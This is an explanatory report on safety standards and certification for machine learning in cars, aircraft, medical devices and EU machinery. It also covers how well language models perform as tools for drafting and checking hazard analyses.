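Three ISO documents apply to ML components in cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers those caused by functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends the other two for AI.

| Problem | Main documents |
|---|---|
| The image sensor stops working | ISO 26262 |
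| A hardware fault changes one of the pedestrian network's weights | ISO 26262, as tailored by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The network misses people under umbrellas | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The driver relies on emergency braking and stops watching the road | ISO 21448 |
| A learned engine controller gives a dangerous command | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

The engine controller falls outside ISO 21448 because that standard covers functions that depend on sensing and understanding the car's surroundings.

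All three documents are voluntary. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules, while in the EU a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A company can claim conformity to ISO/PAS 8800 but not to TR 5469. However, ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore centres on an assurance argument (in effect a safety case for the AI system) that developers write for their own project, and an assessor still has to judge whether that argument is sound.

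### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

The document does not cover hazard analysis. The vehicle's engineers carry it out under the other standards and pass safety requirements for the AI system to its developers. The developers then define the range of inputs, choose measurements and thresholds, and derive more detailed requirements that limit particular kinds of error.

The clause on data describes a life cycle for each data set, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. It includes a safety analysis of the data set. If this analysis showed that annotators skip seated people, the developers would add a requirement for labelled images of seated people and check that the finished data set meets it. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that each AI safety requirement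 needs a link to its data requirements, and each data requirement needs a link back.

The assurance argument combines several categories of evidence, and the document discusses when to use numerical targets and when to use qualitative arguments. It includes a causal chain, much like Burton's, from the root cause of an error to its effect on safety. Other clauses cover training software, data collection from cars on the road, and the retraining and reapproval of a model.

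*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating the charge in a car's battery, describes how the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 allows developers to adjust the requirements if the AI system can't meet them. Changing a requirement is legitimate if another part of the car covers the risk, for instance a radar that detects the people the camera misses, but otherwise the change only makes the requirement easier to meet.

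According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 has a gap at Level 3, where the car drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. The standard assumes that somebody has already divided the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, and the paper says this hasn't been done for Level 3.

That step can change the network's target by a factor of 100, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car is allowed to cause at most one serious collision in 100 million hours. If one perception error in 100 leads to such a collision, the perception software can be allowed one error in a million hours. If the rest of the car corrects nearly all errors, so that only one in 10,000 leads to a collision, the perception software can be allowed one error in 10,000 hours. Which target applies depends on software that another team may not have finished.

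The other gap concerns large language models, which some developers want to build into cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines a delayed steering command and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. At 50 km/h, a command that arrives one second late takes effect 14 metres too far down the road, even if it is otherwise correct. ISO/PAS 8800 also has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims people intend. The carmaker can limit the effects of misalignment, but only the model's supplier can change how the model was trained.

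For self-driving cars, developers can also use ISO/TS 5083, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists as published in 2025. One annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. UL 4600 covers similar vehicles, with a focus on the safety case.

### Hazards from parts with no ASIL

ISO 26262 grades the least risky malfunctions QM, for quality management, instead of giving them an ASIL. A QM grade means that ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that companies wrongly treat QM parts as irrelevant to safety.

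The grade depends on severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while 6 or less gives QM.

In the main example, a car lets its driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. While the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, so it offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the function is classed as QM. They add that the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable.

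ISO 21448 doesn't use exposure at this point. If an injury is possible and the driver can't always prevent it, the developers have to assess the remaining risk. The same wrong location, rated QM under ISO 26262, is therefore a hazard that needs further work under ISO 21448. The QM rating also depends on such roads being rare. If they were common enough for E4, the total would be 8 and the function would need ASIL B.

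The example shows that the gap exists but not how often it causes harm, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume the remaining risk is too high without measuring it. Their sample requirements also need work. The software must be right at least 99% of the time about whether the car is on a suitable road, and must be wrong no more than once in ten hours. It gives at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as one classification, the first requirement would allow 1,800 mistakes in that time, while the second allows only one.

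The conclusion still holds, because QM was meant to cover only malfunctions, and a component can misread a road without malfunctioning. Companies can fix the problem without a new standard by running the ISO 21448 analysis on every AI perception component, whatever its ASIL.

### Aircraft: European guidance and proposed rules

In civil aviation, an authority normally has to approve a design before an aircraft carries passengers. The main European guidance on ML is Issue 02 of the Concept Paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in March 2024. It isn't binding, but EASA can apply parts of it to a particular project.

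The guidance sorts applications by the human's role. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decision and carries it out. At Level 2, the AI system can decide and act, but a person oversees and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person at most monitors it remotely. Issue 02 covers only the first two levels.

EASA also limits how critical an ML component can be. For supervised learning, in which developers train on labelled examples, it will initially accept no ML components at levels A or B, the two most critical of aviation's software levels. For learning from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. A manufacturer also cannot lower the level by splitting a function between several items inside an ML component, which rules out the aviation equivalent of using two ASIL B networks to meet an ASIL D requirement.

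Within these limits, EASA replaces part of the conventional development process with "learning assurance". It adds a second V to the V-model, forming a W:

1. The applicant describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then refines them for the ML component. EASA uses "ODD" only for the refined description, whereas carmakers use it for the whole system.
2. The developers derive data requirements from these conditions, then collect, label and check the data.
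3. They train the model and test it on independent data.
4. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
5. They integrate the component and check it against the system's requirements.

In the third step, the applicant must also estimate how much worse the model could perform on new data than in the tests. A simple bound for a finished model, tested on *n* independent examples, is

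true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

where *δ* is the permitted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 examples and *δ* at 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a component that gives advice, but it is far too wide for one whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The bound also holds only if the test examples come from the conditions of actual use. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis.

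When developers can't explain a model well enough, EASA expects measures to deal with the remaining risk. It also distinguishes explanations for accident investigators, who may need details of how the model behaved, from those for pilots, who need a short, timely reason for the model's advice.

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which applies its requirements for high-risk AI to aviation through aviation's own safety rules. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list areas such as air taxis,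 air traffic control and ground handling.

In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but not the second. It also listed Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, symbolic AI (based on explicit rules) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). EASA (2026) consulted on it until 12 August. In late 2026 an applicant therefore had a published guidance document, a proposed successor and proposed rules, but no finished set of AI rules for aviation.

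### The joint standard and the American approach

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to satisfy such rules. The standards bodies SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which will describe a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*, the group completed its seventh draft in 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September of that year.

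The standard was still under development the following June, according to EUROCAE's annual report (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE has planned companion reports, including one on gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. A manufacturer can work from the draft but can't yet claim to conform to a published edition.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has given individual projects priority over general rules. Its 2024 roadmap sets out seven principles, including using existing aviation processes where they work, starting with less critical functions and avoiding describing AI as if it were a person. Responsibility stays with the system's designers. The roadmap is a strategy, so the binding requirements are still the ordinary airworthiness rules. The FAA settles new questions about evidence in an "issue paper" for each project.

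Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The network is rated level D, the lowest level for systems that can affect safety. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence could satisfy the rules.

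The case is a weak precedent for networks that process camera images. The old algorithm serves as a nearly complete specification for the altitude network, but no algorithm can supply the right answer for every picture of a runway. A pilot about to land also has less time to question a wrong answer.

### Why aircraft don't learn in flight

EASA and the FAA are both starting with models that no longer change. EASA's Issue 02 requires the model to be "frozen" at approval, and the FAA will at first approve only "learned" AI, not "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

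An approval applies to a particular design and is based on tests of it. If 1,000 aircraft each retrained their networks on their own flights, they would soon carry 1,000 different networks that nobody had tested. Hours flown by one aircraft would no longer count as evidence for the others. After an accident, investigators would have to reconstruct the network's weights at the time it happened.

Manufacturers can still use flight data to retrain the model on the ground, then test the new version and submit it for approval. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, training a model by trial and error in a simulator and freezing it before anyone flies with it.

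### Medical devices: good practice and thin public evidence

Medical device law binds manufacturers in the US and the EU, but the best-known document on ML is a voluntary one, the ten principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025.

Under these principles, the data should represent the intended patients, and the test data should be independent of the training data. Tests should reflect clinical conditions, and developers should monitor the model after release. The principles set no error rates or sample sizes, so the manufacturer and the regulator have to settle these for each device.

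One principle concerns the performance of the doctor and the model together, which a test of the model alone can't measure. Suppose a model finds 95% of bleeds in brain scans and a radiologist finds 92%. If they miss different bleeds, the two together will find more than either alone. But if the radiologist starts to trust the model and looks less carefully at scans it hasn't flagged, the two together may do no better than the model alone.

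Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Like other comparative arguments, this one is weak if the older device has little evidence behind it.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices. Of these summaries, 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients tested. Another 81.6% did not give the patients' ages, so a hospital with many elderly patients could not tell from them whether anyone had tested the device on people of that age.

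In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) checked whether authorised devices had been studied using patients' data. Of 521 devices, 226 (43%) had no published clinical validation, and only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

Both studies rely on public information, and the FDA sees more than it publishes. They therefore show what evidence hospitals can check, but can't establish that the FDA approved devices without evidence. Not every device needs a randomised trial, either. For a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber, a comparison with careful manual measurements may be enough.

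*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that some problems could have been found before release. The figures don't measure harm to patients, since a recall can be for a minor software fault.

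Small samples can hide such problems. If only ten of the bleeds in a test were imaged on one type of scanner and the program found nine, its true detection rate for that scanner could be as low as 56%. Change control plans can specify the tests for a later version, but they don't make up for a first test that was too small.

### Machinery: two EU laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive written before anyone sold machines with learned safety functions. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines with built-in systems of this kind.

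The wording "self-evolving behaviour" is unclear when applied to a network that is frozen before sale. A robot that keeps learning in the factory clearly has self-evolving behaviour. A frozen network that stops the robot when a person approaches acquired its behaviour through ML, but that behaviour doesn't evolve after sale. Manufacturers take a legal risk if they conclude that the frozen network doesn't need outside assessment, so it makes sense to settle the question with an assessor early in the design.

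Under the regulation, a machine with a self-evolving control system must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these records are kept for a year. The risk assessment must also cover foreseeable changes in behaviour after sale. These conditions do not set a permitted miss rate for a person detector, so that rate must still come from the risk assessment.

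The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI, covering risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic records, human oversight, accuracy and security. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products and the product needs an outside assessment. The 2024 text directly covered machinery and medical devices, among other products, while equivalent requirements for cars and aircraft were to come through their own laws.

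The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed amendments to the AI Act and to the EU's basic aviation law. A main reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties was the delay in writing the standards for high-risk AI. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for more than 18 months before the duties for built-in AI start. A manufacturer has to read the amended versions of the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together, because a duty from the 2024 text might apply to a machine under either law.

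Harmonised standards would normally supply the detail. If the EU has officially listed a standard, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards for the AI Act. Existing machinery standards help with relays, controllers and ordinary software, but they contain no accepted test for a learned person detector. Until such a test exists, the outside assessor has to judge the supplier's evidence case by case, as in the arrangement that TÜV SÜD and QuantPi announced. TS 22440 could eventually provide a common basis, though a technical specification doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity.

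### Why the sectors differ

The rules differ partly because the hazards differ. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and one failure can kill hundreds of people, so aviation authorities restrict how critical an ML component can be. A robot arm can usually stop within a second, so simple limits and an emergency stop are effective. A car can often brake safely, but braking can cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. A diagnostic program usually harms one patient at a time, but its errors may fall mainly on one group of patients, so regulators are more concerned with which patients the test data includes.

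The form of the evidence depends partly on who certifies the product. EASA and the FAA examine a design before use and can negotiate the evidence for each project. American carmakers certify their own products, so they have a greater need for someone outside the company to review their assurance arguments. Medical reviewers see many similar devices, which encourages them to compare new devices with earlier ones. For machinery, the law requires an outside assessor for certain machine-learned safety functions because manufacturers would otherwise be judging a technology with little track record themselves.

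Whether a person can correct a system's error depends mostly on time. A pilot has minutes to consider a recommended altitude, and a radiologist can look at a scan again. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 50 km/h travels 21 metres before touching the brake, while an emergency braking system must detect the pedestrian and stop the car within 19 metres. The driver can't serve as a back-up, so the evidence of safety has to come from the car. Even when there is time, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. The person needs training, a clear warning and a realistic chance to notice the error.

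| | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices | Machinery in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | AI safety requirements derived from the vehicle's hazards | System requirements, with detailed operating conditions for the ML component | Intended use and intended patients | Risk assessment, including foreseeable changes in behaviour |
| Data | Life cycle and safety analysis for each data set | Requirements derived from the operating conditions, with checks on labels and coverage | Representative patients, with separate test data | Description in the technical file; quality duties in the AI Act |
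| Verification | Component and vehicle tests, joined in an assurance argument | Independent tests, performance bounds and checks on the aircraft's computer | Clinical performance, often compared with an existing device | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| Run-time monitoring | Safety measures in the car and data from the road | Data recording, monitoring and human oversight | Monitoring of performance after release | Limits on task and movement, with records of safety decisions |
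| Change | Retraining, new tests and renewed approval before release | Frozen model; a new version needs assessment and approval | New submission, or a change within an authorised plan | New assessment after a substantial modification |

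## Machine learning as a tool for safety engineers

The rules for cars, aircraft and machines mostly concern ML inside the finished product. Engineers also use ML, mainly large language models, to draft hazard analyses, requirements, code, tests and safety arguments. TR 5469 assigns such tools to usage levels B1 and B2.

### Harm from a tool that never runs in the car

A development tool can insert an error into the product or fail to reveal an existing one. The table gives invented examples for the car with emergency braking.

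| The model drafts | Error in the draft | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Leaves out the lorry close behind a car that brakes for no reason | Very little, because later work starts from this analysis |
| Requirements | Asks for detection from 16 metres instead of 19 | A braking test with the finished car |
| Code | Brakes only if two pedestrians are in the path | A test with one pedestrian |
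| Tests | Include only adults | A reviewer who compares them with the hazard analysis |
| Safety argument | Cites test results from before the network was retrained | An assessor who opens the test record |

Omitting the lorry does the most damage. Without that entry, nobody sets a limit on needless braking or tests for it, so the car passes all its tests.

### Tool qualification

Tool qualification means collecting evidence that a tool is trustworthy enough for a particular use. IEC 61508 sorts tools that run only during development into three classes. T1 tools, such as requirements support tools (UL, 2024), produce no output that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code. T2 tools test or verify the product, so they can miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can end up in the executable code. According to MathWorks, a T3 tool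 needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or manual, and every new version needs qualifying, though the developer can reuse earlier evidence.

ISO 26262 uses two ratings to set a tool's confidence level, which Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* defines. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it couldn't. Tool error detection is the confidence that the team will prevent or catch such malfunctions, rated TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything else. A TI2 tool rated TD1, TD2 or TD3 gets tool confidence level TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 respectively. TCL1 tools need no qualification, and TCL3 tools need the most.

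Aviation uses DO-330, which has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that other industries can use it if they define their own criteria for choosing a level. For the most critical aircraft software, a tool whose output becomes part of the software needs TQL-1, and a tool that could miss an error and whose results replace other checks needs TQL-4. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, notes that qualification is necessary only when nobody verifies the tool's output.

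Here is how a language model that drafts a hazard analysis would fare:

- **IEC 61508:** It resembles a requirements support tool, which would make it T1. But that example suits software that stores what engineers write. A model that supplies the content can indirectly determine what the code does, so T3 is the safer reading. The developer would then need a specification for the model to conform to, and "find every hazard" isn't one that anybody can test.
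- **ISO 26262:** It is TI2, because a missed hazard is an error that reaches the car. With TD1 the team could use it unqualified, and with TD3 it would be TCL3.
- **DO-330:** The aviation criteria cover software tools, so they apply only by analogy. If the team uses the draft to cut back its own analysis, TQL-4 is the nearest match for critical software. If engineers verify the whole draft, the tool needs no qualification.

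The grade in ISO 26262 and DO-330 therefore depends mainly on the people who check the draft. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a claim of TD1 needs strong support, such as redundant tools or laborious review of the results. Vendors are tempted to claim TD1 without that support because the alternative, qualifying the tool, is hard for a language model. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, lists what DO-330 would require for that program: documented operational requirements, a verification plan, a process for reporting anomalies and control over which version developers use. Each release that changes the program's capabilities may also need requalification, which would be hard to manage for a hosted language model because it can change without its users knowing.

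*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) objects that qualification treats each output as correct or incorrect. A hazard list can be dangerous because of what it omits, even if every entry is correct. The paper makes the same objection to the committee draft of TS 22440, which has an annex on AI-based software tools.

### How well language models analyse hazards

Engineers mainly use three methods to identify hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each part could fail and what would happen as a result. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each function. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe commands. For example, a braking command can be missing when the car needs to brake, given when braking would cause harm, badly timed, or too short.

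The largest recent test covers the risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that accelerates unintentionally, with reference answers written by certified engineers. Nine language models received descriptions of 1,000 of the situations and had to describe the hazard, then rate its severity, exposure and controllability to arrive at an ASIL.

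The best score for the ASIL was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare ratings count as much as common ones. A program with a few fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian is at risk, scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Rating a hazard too high only costs money. In one case, the engineers chose E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B, while a model chose C3 instead of C1, which gives ASIL D. The dangerous error is rating a hazard QM when it needs an ASIL. The models did this for 14.9% of the hazards that needed an ASIL when they were given three worked examples, and for 41.0% when they also had to write out their reasoning before answering.

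Overall accuracy can hide dangerous errors. The highest accuracy in the study, 53.3%, came from a model that wrote out its reasoning. The reference ratings are skewed towards QM, so a model can probably gain accuracy by answering QM more often, even while making more of these errors.

In *SAFARI*, another language model scored the models' written hazard descriptions against text by engineers. Its scores correlated well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. Most models named nearly all the people at risk, but for the chain of events that leads to the accident, the best average was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original scale of 1 to 5. The engineers' text may partly explain these low scores. In one published example it mentions a downhill road, but the scenario printed above it has no slope. Wu and colleagues write that the models "generally perform well" at this task,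 which makes the results sound better than they were.

There is less evidence on the other methods. Siddique cites S. Qi and colleagues (2025), who tested four leading models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios were valid. He also cites Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024), who found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 listed in an STPA. By contrast, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy on STPA models built by engineers and researchers in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) considers a form of FMEA that also covers diagnostics, and calls the risk of invented content unacceptable when a language model works alone. It proposes tying each draft to a database that links requirements to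 designs, tests, evidence and clauses of the standard.

The figures for HAZOP and STPA show how much of a draft is wrong but not how many hazards it misses, which matters more for safety. *SAFARI* doesn't measure missed hazards either, because the models were given each dangerous situation and didn't have to identify it themselves.

### A model that checks its own analysis

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool with checks on its own output. A language model proposes the controllers in a system and their commands. Ordinary software then creates four slots for each controller's command, one for each way a command can be unsafe. Three controllers with four commands each would produce 48 slots. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

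The tool then runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording, missing statements of confidence and standards that aren't on a reference list. It won't produce a PDF while errors remain unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block.

These checks can establish that the analysis is complete in form, but not that it covers the hazards, because the slots depend on the model's own list of controllers. If the model's list omits the driver, who can press the accelerator during emergency braking, there is no slot for the driver and the check still passes. An assessor could also misread the record. For one model, eight replies broke off early and the tool entered them as "not applicable", which looks like a judgement about the hazard.

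Tetteh and colleagues had five models list unsafe commands for an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an aircraft's automatic landing controller, based on descriptions of each system. The average number of commands listed per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. No safety engineer judged the lists, so the longest may be the most thorough or may just have more unnecessary entries. The five models were also older than the best ones available in 2026.

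The team had better evidence that its instructions improve behaviour. It wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations. Adding 21 rules for good analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. However, the team wrote both the rules and the scoring guide.

Using a second model to judge a safety analysis doesn't settle whether the analysis is sound. Tetteh and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on which principles an analysis covered with those of a keyword search. Agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No experts had scored the same texts, so nobody knows which method was right more often. A model that checks its own draft is also likely to miss the hazards it omitted, for the same reason it omitted them.

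Independent checking works much better for proofs than for hazard lists, because a hazard list, unlike a proof, contains nothing that would show it is complete. In the NASA report *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied whether developers could qualify a proof checker under DO-330 instead of the verification tool itself.

### Repeatability, records and independence

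Several properties that matter for the pedestrian network hardly matter for a drafting tool. The network has to process thirty images a second, but a hazard analysis can run overnight. If a momentary hardware fault spoils a draft, engineers have time to notice and run the tool again.

Repeatability matters more, because engineers need to rerun the tool when the design changes. If they add a radar to the car and the tool then lists ten more unsafe commands, they need to know whether the radar or chance produced them. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design three times, one model listed 128 unsafe commands every time, while another averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17. With the second model, a difference of ten could easily be chance. The first model is easier to work with, but it would miss the same hazards on every run.

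Agreement between lists is hard to measure. The tool originally compared entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controller different names. For most kinds of entry, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points higher when entries were compared by meaning than when they were compared by shared words. A supplier who claims that two runs "agree by 80%" should therefore explain how they matched the entries.

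An assessor also needs a record of the exact model, settings, system description and reply behind each entry, and of the engineer who accepted it. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends including AI tools in configuration management so that engineers can trace these details. By default, Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores only a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes) of each request and reply. An assessor can use the hash to check that a saved text is unaltered but can't recover the text from it, so for safety work the full text should be kept as well.

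Independence matters because one model can now write the requirements, the code and the tests. If it uses "pedestrian" to mean "person on foot" throughout, it may write code that ignores wheelchair users and tests that never include them, so the tests won't catch the omission.

### Is expert review enough?

Siddique describes four ways in which an automated draft can weaken expert review, which is the usual defence of using such drafts. Engineers think within the draft's categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt hazards that the model didn't list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

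He illustrates the combined effect with an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone and a model that finds 65%. Each mechanism reduces the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the draft omits:

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.086

Together, the engineer and the model find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. If the engineer first writes a list and then asks the model for additions, they find 90%.

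Siddique says he chose these factors for illustration. The factor of 0.3 assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% of the hazards, although the obvious ones usually turn up early. The calculations also contain slips. He writes that the model would have to find 74% of the hazards for the review to match the engineer alone, but his formula gives 84%. His formula also gives 84% for the combined lists of an engineer and a model working separately. That is less than the 85% the engineer finds alone, even though combining lists can't remove hazards. His advice to start with the engineer's own list is sensible, but the numbers don't show how much it helps.

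Experiments on other kinds of work give a mixed picture. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, and four that didn't. Five of those that found it used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, the effect was much weaker or absent. (The survey's subgroups add up to ten studies, so its counts are approximate.)

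This supports expert review, but mainly for judging answers that are already written down. An engineer who sees ASIL D beside a minor hazard can disagree with the rating, but noticing that a hazard is missing is a different task. Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Two engineers checked each *SAFARI* case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, but both started from existing ratings, which may have made their judgments more alike.

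The value of a draft hazard analysis also depends on what the team would do without it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) points out that developers of ML products seldom analyse hazards in advance, and proposes a partly automated STPA with human oversight at critical steps. An incomplete list of hazards is probably better than none for such a team, but at a carmaker with experienced safety engineers, the draft has to be better than what they would have found themselves.

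Companies could measure how well engineers who use AI tools still judge for themselves. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted cases in which people had been right on their own but gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from an AI system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes two tests for the people who approve AI systems. In the first, approvers spend 90 minutes using HAZOP guidewords to search for unrecorded objections without automated help. In the second, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

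For hazard analysis, the planted errors should include omissions. A company could delete ten known hazards from a draft and count how many the reviewers restore. If they restore six, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the company would need to pool results from many reviews to justify a TD1 rating.
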